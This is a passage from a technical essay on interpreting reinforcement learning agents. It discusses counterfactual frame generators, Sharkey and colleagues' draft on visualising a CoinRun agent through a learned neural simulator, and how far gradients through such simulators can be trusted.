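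An older problem also remains, which is that features that occur together are hard to separate, like a lawn mower and the grass under it. A frame that maximises the value in CoinRun would probably show both the coin and the end wall, even if the agent responded to only one of them. Repeating the search with a generator trained without any signal from the agent would test for hidden patterns but would not solve this problem, and such a generator might again leave out the ball.

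A generative model can be trained to keep small objects without involving the agent. In *Counterfactual State Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Agents via Generative Deep Learning*, Olson, Khanna and colleagues (2021) ignored the error of any pixel that was already within about two brightness levels, out of 255, of its correct value. This stops thousands of nearly perfect background pixels from outweighing a few wrong ones, so the model keeps objects such as the bullets in Space Invaders.

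### Changing a real frame as little as possible

Olson and colleagues used their generator to answer a narrower question. They took a real frame in which the agent moves left and looked for the smallest change that would make the agent move right. They call the altered frame a counterfactual state. *Redefining Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (2022), an overview of the field, describes their method as the first to generate counterfactuals for such agents.

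Olson and colleagues' system separates the information in a frame that matters to the agent's choice of action from everything else. An encoder compresses the frame to 16 numbers, and a second network tries to predict the agent's action probabilities from those numbers. Training pushes the encoder to make this prediction impossible. The generator rebuilds the frame from both the 16 numbers and the action probabilities, so information relevant to the choice must come from the probabilities. To alter a frame, Olson and colleagues keep the 16 numbers and supply different probabilities.

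Simply setting "right" to 100% could give unrealistic pictures, because the agent rarely produces such an output. They therefore look for a plausible set of probabilities by gradient descent in a compressed version of the agent's last hidden layer, minimising

$$\lVert z - z_0 \rVert^2 + \log\big(1 - \pi(z, a')\big).$$

Here $z_0$ represents the original frame and $\pi(z, a')$ is the probability of the desired action $a'$. The first term keeps the change small and the second raises the probability of the new action.

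In one Seaquest example, a new enemy appears on the left, and the agent would turn round and fire. In another, the generator drew the player's submarine twice, once in each place its inputs suggested, although no training frame showed it more than once.

Olson and colleagues then tested whether the generated counterfactual states help people spot a flawed agent. They trained one normal Space Invaders agent and one that could not see its own ship, with nearly equal scores. After watching videos of both, 17 of 30 participants picked out the flawed agent, and none could name the flaw. After studying the counterfactual states, 27 picked it out and 60% named the flaw correctly. The clue was that the ship never moved in the flawed agent's counterfactual states.

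Another 30 people saw real frames instead. For each original, the software searched 25 million recorded frames for one where the agent acted differently, choosing the frame with the most similar internal activations. The number of correct answers fell from 19 to 14, a drop that was not statistically significant. In the experiments on InceptionV1, by contrast, photographs helped people more than synthetic images. The tasks differ, because here people needed two frames that differ in one respect. The recorded frames often included no such match for the original, so the nearest frame might have a different set of aliens or show the start of a new game.

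The pictures may have been less accurate than this success suggests. *GANterfactual-RL* (Huber, Demmler and colleagues, 2023) fed counterfactual frames back to the agents to test whether they took the intended action. With Olson's method, they did so in only 17% to 28% of cases, and the two Space Invaders agents from Olson's study were at the bottom of that range. The participants had found a real flaw using pictures that mostly did not produce the action they were labelled with. This was possible because the decisive clue was an object that did not move.

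Huber and colleagues proposed a simpler method. They sort recorded frames by the action the agent chose and train a network to translate frames from one group into another, much as other networks turn pictures of horses into pictures of zebras. A second network classifies the result as real or generated and predicts which action it belongs to, and translating the frame back must recover the original. The method needs no access to the agent's internals. The agents, which had five or six actions to choose from, chose the intended action for 46% to 70% of the translated frames.

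They tested it with three Ms. Pac-Man agents trained on different rewards, including one that had learned mainly to avoid ghosts. Participants could score up to three points in total for identifying which objects mattered most to each agent. They averaged 0.8 without counterfactuals, 1.18 with Olson's and 1.65 with the new ones. But the better understanding did not help them choose the right agent for a given goal, and some complained of visual artefacts.

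The input is also a problem, because these agents receive four successive frames, but Olson's and Huber's generators produce only one. To check the agent's response, Huber and colleagues copied that frame four times. The copied frames show no motion, so a ghost running towards Pac-Man looks the same to the agent as one running away. *SAFE-RL* (2024) criticises this shortcut and uses saliency maps to guide the generator.

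The field has stayed small. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) counts only five methods that explain an action through counterfactual states, three of which use generative adversarial networks, the type of generator that Huber used. It also reproduces a generated frame meant to show when Ms. Pac-Man would go left, but Ms. Pac-Man is missing from the frame. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Decisions in Self-adaptive Systems* (August 2026) reports that researchers have still applied such methods only in simple environments like grid worlds and Atari. Work on image classifiers has meanwhile moved to diffusion models, which build a picture by removing noise step by step (*FiRe*, 2026).

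A generator is unnecessary when the game's state is a short list of discrete variables, such as the agent's square and whether it holds a key, because a program can search directly for the smallest change that alters the agent's action. *STACHE* (Elashkin and Grumberg, 2025) does this with an exact search, which rules out generator errors such as an invented submarine. If the agent sees only pixels, the researcher needs access to the game's internal variables to get such a list.

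### Frames without a history

A generator makes the gradient useful within one timestep, where plain gradient ascent failed. It does not help with causes that act through the environment, because Rupprecht's search optimises only one state, or a short stack of frames in the driving simulator, and the agent never acts on the result in the game. For a recurrent agent, the researcher would also have to choose a hidden state to go with the frame, since the generator does not supply one.

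Realistic frames preserve some of the information that noisy ones lose. In the T-shaped maze, a generator trained on the agent's own frames would probably draw a wall close to one side of the agent, which would keep the trace of the grass tile. But a researcher could not tell from the frame that the agent had walked to that wall because of the grass. Likewise, a high-value frame in CoinRun might show the character just short of the coin, but not which jumps brought it there or whether it would go on to touch the coin. Olson and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not explain the long-term effects of following a policy.

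Some researchers have tried to show how an agent's situation changes over time, which a single frame cannot. According to *Counterfactual Explanations for Continuous Action Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Frost and colleagues (2021) steered agents into varied unseen states and let users watch what happened next. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* (2025) describes a "reverse world model" that, when a user expected a different action, generates an earlier state from which the agent would have chosen it. In a study, these earlier states made participants significantly better at identifying what in the environment had caused a failure. Generating them requires a network that has learned how one state of the environment leads to another, which a single-frame generator has not learned.

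## Replacing the environment with a learned simulator

In 2021, Sharkey, Braun, Kwon and Chiswick proposed optimising whole rollouts. They trained a neural network to simulate CoinRun and had their recurrent agent play inside the simulation. Because the agent and the simulator are both neural networks, backpropagation can trace how the agent's action affects the next frame. Rupprecht and colleagues had searched for single frames, but *Saliency as causality*, a draft article by Sharkey's team, argues that single frames cannot show how an agent coordinates its behaviour over time.

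### A network that imitates a game

The simulator comes from work on planning. In *Recurrent Environment Simulators*, Chiappa, Racaniere and colleagues (2017) trained networks to predict a game's future frames from past frames and the player's actions. Their simulator is an LSTM with 1,024 units between two convolutional networks. One compresses the latest frame into a list of numbers, and the other generates the next frame from the LSTM's state. Sharkey's team used an LSTM of the same size with a small image decoder.

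In Chiappa's simulator, an action arrives as a list $a$ with a 1 for the chosen action and a 0 for every other. With $m$ for the LSTM's hidden state, each update begins with

$$v_t = \big(W^m m_{t-1}\big) \odot \big(W^a a_{t-1}\big),$$

where $\odot$ multiplies the two lists entry by entry. Since $a$ contains a single 1, the product $W^a a$ is just one column of $W^a$, and each action rescales the simulator's memory in its own way. The LSTM then combines $v_t$ with the compressed frame to work out its new state. In an earlier simulator by Oh and colleagues (2015), the action affected only the predicted frame and reached the state indirectly.

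Such a network can be trained to predict each frame from the real previous frame or from its own previous prediction. In use, it has only its predictions. Chiappa and colleagues found that simulators trained only on real frames failed to simulate the game correctly. In Seaquest, the fish soon disappeared and no new ones swam in from the sides. Simulators trained on their own predictions continued the game much better, but the fish were blurrier. Both faults matter for interpretability because an object that vanishes from the simulation can no longer affect the agent, and a blurred object may not trigger the neurons that detect it.

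The best simulators were good for their time. Chiappa and colleagues tested them on ten Atari games, a car-racing game and 3D mazes, predicting 100 or 200 steps ahead. A person played simulated Pong for 500 steps. In a simulated maze, someone turned a full circle and found the same walls as before, which is the kind of persistence that external memory depends on. (In one case the player also walked straight through a painting on a wall. Paintings were rare in the training data.)

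### From a latent vector to a rollout

Sharkey's team made the simulator part of a VAE that compresses and rebuilds whole recorded rollouts. The agent sits inside the decoder, where it receives the simulated frames and chooses actions in response. With hats for the learned parts, the decoder runs

$$\hat{o}_t = \hat{g}(\hat{s}_t), \qquad h_t = f(h_{t-1}, \hat{o}_t), \qquad a_t = \pi(h_t), \qquad \hat{s}_{t+1} = \hat{E}(\hat{s}_t, a_t).$$

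Here $f$ and $\pi$ are the original agent, $\hat{g}$ is the image decoder and $\hat{E}$ is the LSTM. The team describes its search in words. In a simplified form, where the latent vector $z$ only sets the simulator's starting state, it is

$$z^* = \arg\max_z \; u \cdot h_T(z).$$

$T$ is the chosen timestep and $u$ is the chosen direction in the agent's hidden state. For a single neuron, $u$ has one entry of 1 and is otherwise zero. The whole procedure is as follows:

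1. Let the trained agent play the real game and record its rollouts.
2. Train the encoder and the simulator to reproduce these rollouts, without changing the agent.
3. Pick a latent vector and run the decoder forwards to generate a rollout.
4. Backpropagate from the target at step $T$ through the agent and the simulator, step by step, to the latent vector.
5. Change the latent vector a little in the direction that raises the target, and repeat from step 3.

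The simulation is deterministic, so one latent vector fixes the entire rollout. In CoinRun, this includes the parts of the level out of view at the start, so the search can place an obstacle that the agent reaches only fifteen steps later.

The simulator supplies the three derivatives that the game's code lacks: $\hat{g}_s$ for the way the state appears on screen, $\hat{E}_s$ for what persists, and $\hat{E}_a$ for the effect of an action. In the earlier toy loop, the next state was $0.8s + 0.3a$, and the true derivative of $h_2$ was $+0.9$. With recorded frames held fixed, backpropagation gave $-0.5$. Suppose a simulator learns the slightly wrong rule $0.78s + 0.32a$. Backpropagation through it gives

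$$-0.5 + 0.78 + 0.32 \times 2 = 0.92,$$

which has the right sign and is close to the truth. The lamp that comes on only above a threshold is a harder case. A simulator made of smooth functions will replace the jump with a steep slope, and the width of that slope depends on the network and its training data. The gradient then describes the imitation's slope and may or may not point towards the real threshold.

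The simulator also keeps the frames consistent with one another, which is at least as useful as providing derivatives. When the search could change both frames of the switch example freely, it produced a lamp that came on without the agent pressing the switch. In the decoder, the second frame has to follow from the first and the agent's action, as far as the simulator has learned the rule. An agent that uses its position as a memory can therefore still do so.

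### Getting past the choice of action

The action route includes $\pi_h$, the derivative of the action with respect to the hidden state. For an agent that chooses among discrete actions, this derivative is zero almost everywhere. Even a perfect simulator would not change this, because $\pi_h$ belongs to the agent.

*Saliency as causality* states that the team passed gradients through the random sampling of actions, but also that the generated rollouts contain only the most probable action at each step. These statements are hard to reconcile, and the draft doesn't explain how gradients pass through the choice of action in either case. The exact procedure could be checked in the team's public GitHub repository, which contains its models and experiments.

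ÚFAL's university course slides *NPFL122, Lecture 12* name two standard ways to do it, in connection with training agents that have discrete actions.

A straight-through estimator leaves the forward pass unchanged, but in the backward pass the software treats the action list as if it were the list of probabilities. Suppose the agent has a probability of 0.7 of jumping and 0.3 of staying put, and it jumps, so the action list is $(1, 0)$. Suppose also that in the simulator, a neuron's later activation rises by 2 per unit of "jump" and doesn't depend on "stay". The estimated effect of raising the jump probability to 0.71 is then a rise of 0.02 in the activation. The rollout itself wouldn't change, since the agent was already jumping, but the estimate can still give the search a direction.

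The alternative, Gumbel-softmax, replaces the choice with a blend,

$$y_i = \frac{\exp\big((\log \pi_i + \xi_i)/\tau\big)}{\sum_k \exp\big((\log \pi_k + \xi_k)/\tau\big)},$$

where $\pi_i$ is the probability of action $i$, $\xi_i$ is random noise and $\tau$ controls how close the blend comes to a single action. Without noise, the probabilities 0.7 and 0.3 stay as they are at $\tau = 1$ and become about 0.99 and 0.01 at $\tau = 0.2$. A simulator like Chiappa's can accept the blend, because multiplying it by $W^a$ gives a weighted average of the columns for the two actions. CoinRun has no button for 70% of a jump, though, so a blended rollout may show things that could never happen in the game.

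The choice between a straight-through estimator and Gumbel-softmax considerably affects how reliable the results are. A straight-through estimator keeps every action in the rollouts legal, but its gradients are approximate. Gumbel-softmax gives exact gradients, but for a game that differs slightly from the real one.

### Keeping the simulator independent of the agent

The team froze the agent's weights while training the simulator. If both could change, training might reduce the reconstruction error by making the agent easier to imitate, and the researcher would end up explaining a different agent from the one trained to play CoinRun. The simulator replaces the outside world, and *Saliency as causality* compares it to *The Matrix*. Some agents use world models for planning, but this agent doesn't consult the simulator when choosing an action.

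The simulator can learn the agent's habits even when the weights are frozen. Chiappa and colleagues reported that their simulators sometimes predicted an event from a sequence of actions that always accompanied it in the training data, rather than from its real cause. A similar error could occur in CoinRun. The agent usually jumps when a buzzsaw is near, so a simulator could learn to draw a buzzsaw whenever the agent jumps. $\hat{E}_a$ would then contain an effect that doesn't exist, and the gradient would make jumps appear to cause buzzsaws, which is a serious error for a method meant to trace causes.

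To check for this dependence, the team put three agents into the decoder: the trained agent, an untrained agent, and a line of code that always chose "jump right". According to the draft, the game's dynamics stayed roughly realistic with all three. The slides by Chiswick and colleagues also show rollouts generated from random actions.

This was the right thing to try, and it would expose a simulator that drew a buzzsaw at every jump. But it relies on looking at samples, and "roughly" could allow for large errors. A stricter test would be to play the same actions in the real game from the same starting point and measure the difference between the frames. Chiappa and colleagues did this over 10,000 sequences per game, though only with actions chosen by the agent that had produced the training data. When people played the simulated Atari games, the simulators with the best long-range accuracy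 tended to break down sooner, apparently because they had fitted the original agent's style of play too closely. The search for an extreme rollout also takes the agent away from its usual play, so accuracy on ordinary rollouts isn't enough.

For future work, the team suggested instead freezing the simulator and retraining the agent inside it, for instance by finding rollouts where the agent gives a high value to something people consider bad and penalising its actions in them.

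### What the team optimised in CoinRun

The first target was the agent's value function. The team searched for rollouts with a high value and for rollouts with a low one. It then optimised the change in value between the first and second halves of a rollout. With an even number $T$ of steps, one can write this as

$$\frac{2}{T}\left(\sum_{t > T/2} V_t \; - \sum_{t \le T/2} V_t\right).$$

If the values over four steps are 0.9, 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, the result is $0.5 - 0.9 = -0.4$. Minimising this difference should produce a rollout where the agent's prospects look good and then worsen. The draft describes sharp drops in value as unexpected failures. Such a rollout has a clear advantage over one of Rupprecht's low-value frames because it can show the jump that got the agent into trouble.

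A rollout with a high value is ambiguous in the same way as a single frame, because the simulator will presumably draw the coin and the end wall together.

The team also searched for rollouts in which the agent takes a specified sequence of actions. In the slides, success is the percentage of actions that match. The draft's example is an agent that consistently moves backwards. The coin in this game is always on the right, so such a rollout might reveal what makes the agent move away from it.

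Finally, the team maximised and minimised the activations of single neurons in the hidden state. The slides show neuron 2 as an example. This is the closest the project came to the original form of feature visualisation, but with a whole rollout instead of an image.

In its summary for the camp, the team reported that it could raise or lower the value and action neurons over whole rollouts or parts of them. It called the results promising but early and said the generator's resolution needed to improve. It is unknown how many of the optimised rollouts would also occur in the real game, which matters more for interpretation than whether the search can move the neurons. One way to find out would be to run the agent in the real game from a matching start.

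### Mixed selectivity and the move to directions

Most single neurons in the hidden state were hard to interpret, even with whole rollouts. The team attributes this to mixed selectivity, a term from neuroscience for neurons that respond to several features of a task, often depending on the context. Neuroscientists have found such neurons in animals performing tasks.

A small example shows why this defeats visualisation of single neurons. Let $b$ measure the presence of a buzzsaw and $x$ the presence of a box, and suppose that two neurons have the activations

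$$n_1 = b + x, \qquad n_2 = b - x.$$

The first neuron fires for either object, while the second fires for a buzzsaw and goes negative for a box, so neither has a simple label. But the sum $n_1 + n_2 = 2b$ depends only on the buzzsaw, and the difference $n_1 - n_2 = 2x$ only on the box. The network therefore represents the two objects separately, along directions that don't align with single neurons.

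The team used principal component analysis (PCA) to look for such directions. PCA finds the direction along which the recorded activations vary most, then the direction of greatest remaining variation at right angles to the first, and so on. In the example, PCA recovers the buzzsaw and box directions if the two objects vary independently and by different amounts. If they vary equally, every pair of perpendicular directions explains the data equally well, so PCA may not return the meaningful pair. PCA also can't recover both meaningful directions if they aren't perpendicular. Hilton's NMF doesn't require perpendicular directions, but it needs activations that are never negative, and the hidden states of recurrent networks usually have both positive and negative values.

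*Saliency as causality* reports that rollouts optimised for directions look more meaningful than those optimised for single neurons, but it has the placeholder "XYZ" where the examples should be. It also switches from principal components to "ICs", presumably independent components, which come from a different method that looks for statistically independent signals. So it is unclear which directions the team visualised or what the team saw in them.

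The case for mixed selectivity is also incomplete. If a neuron's optimised rollouts make no sense to a person, the neuron may respond to several specific features, but a blurry simulator or a poor search could also make the rollouts confusing. To show mixed selectivity, researchers would have to identify the features and demonstrate that the neuron responds to each. Mixed selectivity is plausible for this agent, and the team's failure to interpret single neurons is weak evidence for it.

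### Attribution across timesteps

Once gradients can pass through the whole loop, the researcher can also ask what caused a particular action in a particular rollout. In the draft's main example, the agent jumps over a buzzsaw at the twentieth timestep. The team computed the gradient of that action with respect to the observation pixels and the hidden state. It then measured how closely the hidden-state gradient aligned with each direction to see which directions mattered. If $q$ is this gradient and $u$ is a direction of length 1, a simple measure of alignment is $q \cdot u$. For $q = (3, 1)$ and $u = (0.6, 0.8)$ this gives 2.6, so moving the hidden state a little along $u$ would favour the jump.

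The draft reports that the buzzsaw's pixels and the direction associated with buzzsaws both contributed to the jump just before it happened. This is a good result, but it is weak evidence that the simulator is useful. The buzzsaw was probably already in view when the agent chose to jump, so the ordinary gradient through the agent's own network would very likely have found the same pixels.

To show what the simulator adds, the team could have computed each attribution twice, once normally and once with the gradient blocked wherever it enters the simulator. The difference would be the part of the attribution that passes through the game. In the T-shaped maze of Déletang and colleagues, which the slides also cite, this difference should equal the whole attribution for the agent without memory. The draft contains no such comparison and doesn't establish that the CoinRun agent uses external memory.

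Alignment is also an imperfect measure of contribution because it reflects how the action would respond if the hidden state moved along a direction, but doesn't account for how far the state had actually moved. The alignment with the buzzsaw direction could therefore be large in a scene with no buzzsaw. Hilton's team addressed this by multiplying the gradient by the activation.

The draft also proposes attribution for whole behaviours, such as jumping onto an island in a chasm. The researcher collects many instances of the behaviour and averages the simulator's activity and the action scores at each step to get a typical sequence. For a new rollout, the gradient shows which pixels and hidden-state directions pushed it towards that sequence. This method does need the simulator, because part of the target is the simulated environment's own activity. It is the team's most original idea about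 attribution, but the draft has only a placeholder for the result.

How to interpret a saliency map remains an open question even with better gradients. *Exploratory Not Explanatory* (2019) tested three types of saliency map on Atari games and found that explanations based on these maps are often subjective and unfalsifiable. It concluded that the maps are better for exploring an agent than for explaining it. Sharkey's draft makes the stronger claim that attribution maps make it easy to establish causation in the simulator. This is true only for small changes within the simulator, and a claim about the agent in the real game requires an intervention.

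### Swapping a buzzsaw for a box

The team did try an intervention on the agent. Boxes are safe to land on and buzzsaws are deadly. Whenever the agent's network moved the hidden state in the buzzsaw direction, the team moved it in the box direction instead. With $\Delta_t$ for the change in the hidden state at step $t$, and $u$ and $w$ for the buzzsaw and box directions, both of length 1, the edit amounts to

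$$\Delta_t' = \Delta_t + (u \cdot \Delta_t)(w - u) \qquad \text{whenever } u \cdot \Delta_t > 0.$$

For $\Delta_t = (3, 1)$, $u = (1, 0)$ and $w = (0, 1)$, the result is $(0, 4)$. The 3 units that would have signalled a buzzsaw now signal a box. If the labels are right, the agent should treat buzzsaws as places to land.

*Saliency as causality* reports that the edited agent jumped onto buzzsaws much more often. The draft has no statistics for this, only a note listing what the team meant to report, including the percentage of deaths by buzzsaw with and without the swap.

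When Hilton's team removed the agent's buzzsaw direction in *Understanding RL Vision*, the agent ran into more buzzsaws, which showed that the network had used the direction to avoid them. A swap would test a more specific prediction, that the agent mistakes buzzsaws for boxes and so lands on top of them. An agent that can't see buzzsaws should run into them from any side, so counting landings separately from other collisions would distinguish the two cases.

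The test also needs controls. Editing the hidden state at many timesteps could make the agent play worse in general, and so hit more buzzsaws. Hilton's team could rule this out for its own edit because losses to other hazards hardly changed. Here, repeating the swap with a random direction in place of the box direction would serve the same purpose. The draft describes the outcome in "samples", its word for generated rollouts, so the team seems to have run the test in the simulator. Running it in the real game would require no gradients and would show whether the result depends on the simulator.

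The draft says that in a second swap, the team replaced the "chasm with an island" direction with the "plain chasm" direction, and that the agent then died in chasms much more often, as if it expected to land on an island. That explanation fits the opposite replacement, which would make a plain chasm register as one with an island. The draft may have the two directions reversed, or the team may have exchanged them both ways.

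Later work suggests that the general approach is reasonable. *How does an agent with multiple goals choose a target*, the study of the Heist agent, builds on research by Mini and colleagues, who found channels for cheese in a maze-solving agent and changed where it went by selectively switching them off.

### The draft's own limits

All of these results come from a camp summary, a set of slides and an article whose first line describes it as an unfinished draft. There doesn't seem to be a completed version. ML Anthology's *Sharkey, Lee*, an index page for one of the team, lists eight publications, including 2025 work on sparse autoencoders and a survey from the same year of open problems in interpretability. The method is clear enough to try again, but the findings about the CoinRun agent are better treated as preliminary.

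The team acknowledged the method's limits. They had turned off CoinRun's background images to make the game easier to simulate, so the agent played against plain black. Without backgrounds, the simulator can't reveal mistakes like that of Hilton's network, which mistook a background shape for a coin. The simulation still had visible faults, and the game sometimes continued after the agent had reached the coin.

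Restricting the method to the most probable actions can exclude most real rollouts. If the agent's most probable action has a probability of 0.9 at every step, the chance that it takes that action at all twenty steps of a rollout is $0.9^{20}$, or about 12%. Many departures will be harmless, but according to the draft, a large share of important behaviour could lie outside what the method explores. Chiappa's simulator was also deterministic, so chance events in the environment would be a further problem.

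The method also requires every part of the agent to be differentiable except the choice of action. If part of the agent is an ordinary program, such as a symbolic planner, gradients cannot pass through it, just as they cannot pass through the original environment.

The team worried most about richer games. A model of this size seemed unable to simulate CaveFlyer, another Procgen game, although the team never finished training a simulator for it. In the draft, the team calls its simulator small and primitive and expects newer designs to do better. It also hopes that future agents will learn models of their environment, so that an external simulator would only have to supply what those models get wrong or leave out, including whatever the agent uses as external memory. If that doesn't happen, the team suggests training agents from the start in environments built to be differentiable.

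The draft aimed to study agents somewhat as biologists study animals, by linking behaviour to neural activity, and called this artificial neuroethology. Other groups have since pursued related aims with other tools. *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis* (2025) studies the behaviour and neural activity of recurrent agents in ForageWorld, a large environment with predators and food patches that run out. It finds structured behaviour resembling planning in agents without an explicit world model. In *Interpreting emergent planning in model-free reinforcement learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) use a method that looks for concepts inside the network, and report evidence of learned planning in an agent that plays the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban.

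## How far gradients through a simulator can be trusted

A simulator made of neural networks returns a gradient for every rollout, but that gradient may be of little use. Most of the evidence on when such gradients help comes from robotics, where researchers backpropagate through simulated physics to train agents. They compute the gradient with respect to the agent's weights, whereas feature visualisation computes it with respect to the input. Both gradients pass through the same chain of timesteps, so most of the difficulties found in robotics also apply to feature visualisation.

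### Long rollouts

The gradient across a rollout is a product of matrices, one per timestep. If each step multiplies an effect by 1.1, 100 steps multiply it by about 14,000, while a factor of 0.9 per step shrinks it to about 0.00003 of its original size. Over twenty steps, the length of the buzzsaw example, the totals are only about 6.7 and 0.12, but a CoinRun level can take several hundred steps.

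A huge gradient is correct only over a tiny range. An LSTM's hidden state stays between −1 and 1, so a gradient of 14,000 can hold only for changes of around 0.0001 in the latent vector. Larger steps take the search to rollouts that the gradient contained no information about.

The gradient of an action with respect to an input can be close to zero even when the input determines the action. In a version of Déletang's maze where the agent moves smoothly, a slightly different shade of grass tile may start the agent on a slightly different path, but the agent still ends up against the left wall, and the difference has gone by the end of the corridor. The gradient of the final turn with respect to the tile is then close to zero, although swapping grass for sand would reverse the turn. *On the difficulty of training Recurrent Neural Networks* (2012) similarly describes recurrent networks as systems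 that settle into one of several end states depending on where they start. Crossing the boundary between two end states is enough to make the gradient explode. A reliable memory can therefore produce a gradient that is near zero almost everywhere and very large at the boundaries.

Metz, Freeman and colleagues (2021), in *Gradients are Not All You Need*, measured this growth in Brax, a differentiable physics simulator. Their agent controlled Ant, a simulated four-legged robot. The loss varied smoothly with the agent's weights when computed over a few steps, but became jagged over more steps. Averaging over the randomness in the agent's actions made the loss smooth again, but the variance of the gradients still grew exponentially with the number of steps.

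They illustrate the problem with the function

$$l(x) = 0.1 \sin(xw/\pi) + (x/10)^2 + 0.1,$$

which is a wide bowl with a small ripple on it. At $w = 100$ the ripple never changes the function by more than 0.1, but its slope reaches about 3.2. The slope of the bowl is at most 0.2 anywhere between −10 and 10. The exact gradient therefore describes the ripple almost everywhere, and someone looking for the bottom of the bowl would do better to compare values some distance apart.

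How much the gradients grow depends on the agent as well as the simulator. In the Ant environment, Metz and colleagues found that the gradients exploded with one set of random weights but not when they divided those weights by 100. A researcher therefore has to measure the growth for the agent under study.

Training Ant with gradients through 400 steps failed completely, even after an extensive search for good settings, and limiting the size of the gradients did not fix this. Blocking the gradient at regular intervals did work, but only for a narrow range of interval lengths. With short intervals, the robot typically learned to lunge a little way forward and stay on its feet. Blocking has a particular drawback for feature visualisation, because it removes the gradient's longest routes through the environment, and tracing those routes was a main reason for building the simulator.

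Metz and colleagues think learned simulators are often better behaved than the systems they imitate, because they replace a complicated process with a shallower one. However, *Differentiability in Unrolled Training of Neural Physics Simulators on Transient Dynamics* (2024) derives that gradients also explode over long horizons in neural simulators of chaotic systems.

Gradients can also be wrong without exploding. Shu and colleagues simulated a chain of masses and springs and computed the same gradient in ordinary and double precision. They measured the cosine of the angle between the two results, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. The cosine was close to 1 up to 40 steps, but fell to 0.79 at 80 steps and 0.48 at 320. The loss differed by at most about 0.02%, and the size of the gradient didn't indicate the error. The exact values vary with the hardware and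 80 steps is not a general limit, but repeating the calculation in higher precision is an easy test for any simulator.

### Collisions and thresholds

Suh, Simchowitz and colleagues (*Do Differentiable Simulators Give Better Policy Gradients?*, 2022) asked whether exact gradients at least help when a researcher averages over random variations. Their simplest case is a step function, like the lamp in the earlier example, which comes on only when the starting state $s$ is above 0.5.

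Suppose the researcher adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to $s$. The lamp comes on in about 16% of runs at $s = 0.4$ and in about 18% at $s = 0.41$, so the average of the hidden state $h_2$ rises with $s$ at a rate of about 1.9. But the exact gradient is −0.5 in every run, so averaging it over many runs still gives −0.5. The researcher can recover the correct rate of about 1.9 by comparing the outcomes of many runs, without using any derivatives of the environment.

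Replacing the step with a steep ramp makes the average gradient correct in theory, but it may not help in practice. Suppose the gradient is 0 in 99% of runs and 100 in the other 1%, which land on the ramp. The true average is 1. A batch of 50 runs has a 60% chance of missing the ramp altogether, and the researcher then sees a gradient of zero in every run. Suh and colleagues call this empirical bias.

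In their experiments, the exact gradients did better when one block pushed another through a soft contact, and worse when the contact was a hundred times stiffer. In a friction task, the exact gradients worked best at first, but performance soon fell because they contained no information about an object sliding off a box. The closest task to an Atari game was a version of tennis resembling Breakout. The policy trained with exact gradients missed many of the balls, while gradients estimated from sampled outcomes produced a policy that returned them.

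Researchers can combine the two kinds of gradient. The usual rule gives the exact gradient the weight

$$\alpha = \frac{V_0}{V_0 + V_1},$$

where $V_1$ is its variance and $V_0$ is the variance of the estimate from outcomes. In the lamp example the exact gradient has no variance, so the rule gives it all the weight even though it has the wrong sign. Suh and colleagues therefore added a limit on how far the combined estimate may depart from the one based on outcomes.

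In *Does "Do Differentiable Simulators Give Better Policy Gradients?" Give Better Policy Gradients?*, Onoda, Parmas and colleagues (2026) got strong results on standard robotics tasks by applying the simple rule separately at each timestep, without checking for jumps. They conclude that noise is often a bigger obstacle than hidden bias on these tasks. CoinRun is probably closer to Suh's cases, because touching a buzzsaw ends the level at once and the agent's actions are discrete.

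### Substitutes for a discrete action

Sharkey's team had to pass gradients through the agent's choice of action. A small example shows how the two standard approximations for this, the straight-through estimator and Gumbel-softmax, can go wrong.

Let $y$ be 1 if the agent jumps and 0 if it stays put, and suppose that in the simulator a neuron's later activation is

$$F(y) = 5y - 4y^2.$$

The neuron's activation $F$ is 0 if the agent stays put and 1 if it jumps. If the agent jumps with probability $p$, the average activation is $p$, and its true derivative with respect to $p$ is 1. The straight-through estimator uses the slope of $F$ at the action taken, which is −3 after a jump and 5 after staying put. Its average is $5 - 8p$. At $p = 0.7$ this is −0.6, so the search would make the jump less likely even though jumping activates the neuron. The estimate would be exact if $F$ were a straight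 line.

Gumbel-softmax blends the two actions, so the search can use values of $y$ between 0 and 1. $F$ is highest at $y = 0.625$, where it reaches about 1.56. The search would settle near this partial jump, which activates the neuron more than either real action does. *Rao-Blackwellizing the Straight-Through Gumbel-Softmax Gradient Estimator* (2020) states that, in general, the gradient is unbiased for the blended problem but biased for the original one.

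These errors may be large in a learned simulator. It is trained only on whole actions, so its predictions may be accurate at $y = 0$ and $y = 1$ while nothing constrains its slope at those points or its output between them.

A lower temperature $\tau$ brings the blend closer to a single action and reduces the bias. It also increases the variance, according to *Automatic Differentiation of Agent-Based Models* (2025), because it amplifies the random noise in the formula. A very low temperature nearly restores the original jump between actions, along with its zero gradient.

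The straight-through Gumbel-softmax estimator, a popular hybrid, runs the simulator with a single action and uses the blend only to compute the gradient. *Categorical Reparameterization with Gumbel-Softmax* (2016) mentions discrete actions in reinforcement learning as a use for it. The hybrid keeps every rollout legal, but *Bridging Discrete and Backpropagation* (2023) calls both it and the plain straight-through estimator "clearly biased".

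The researcher can at least check whether the bias is harmful. *Emergence of Language with Multi-agent Games* (2017), which used the hybrid to train networks that exchange messages, compared the hybrid's direction with the true gradient by making small random changes and rerunning the system. The researcher could apply the same test to a latent vector by moving it a little in the suggested direction, generating many rollouts with sampled actions, and checking whether the neuron's average activation rises.

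### Searching with a gradient and explaining with one

Errors in the gradient matter less for a search than for attribution. A search uses the gradient only to decide what to try next, and the researcher can run each candidate and judge the rollout. In attribution, the gradient is the result, so an error in its direction becomes an error in the explanation.

An experiment by Shu and colleagues shows that a search can tolerate a large error in the gradient. Many simulators solve their equations in repeated rounds of correction and stop early to save time. Some then compute the gradient as if the equations had been fully solved. In a fitting task with two rounds, the cosine between this gradient and the exact one was typically about 0.5, an angle of 60 degrees. The two gradients still led to about equally good fits when the target came from the same two-round simulator.

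The tolerance has limits. When the target came from a simulator that had run to completion, fitting with the exact gradient gave an error more than a hundred times smaller than fitting with the inexact one. Feature visualisation has no fixed target, so neither result applies to it directly. Still, an attribution map computed from a gradient 60 degrees off could highlight the wrong pixels, and a reader couldn't tell from the map.

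### Rollouts that exist only in the simulator

A search can also succeed by finding a rollout that depends on the simulator's mistakes. The best-known case comes from training an agent. In *World Models*, David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber (2018) trained a network to imitate a scene from the shooting game Doom in which the player has to dodge fireballs thrown by monsters. They then trained an agent entirely inside the imitation.

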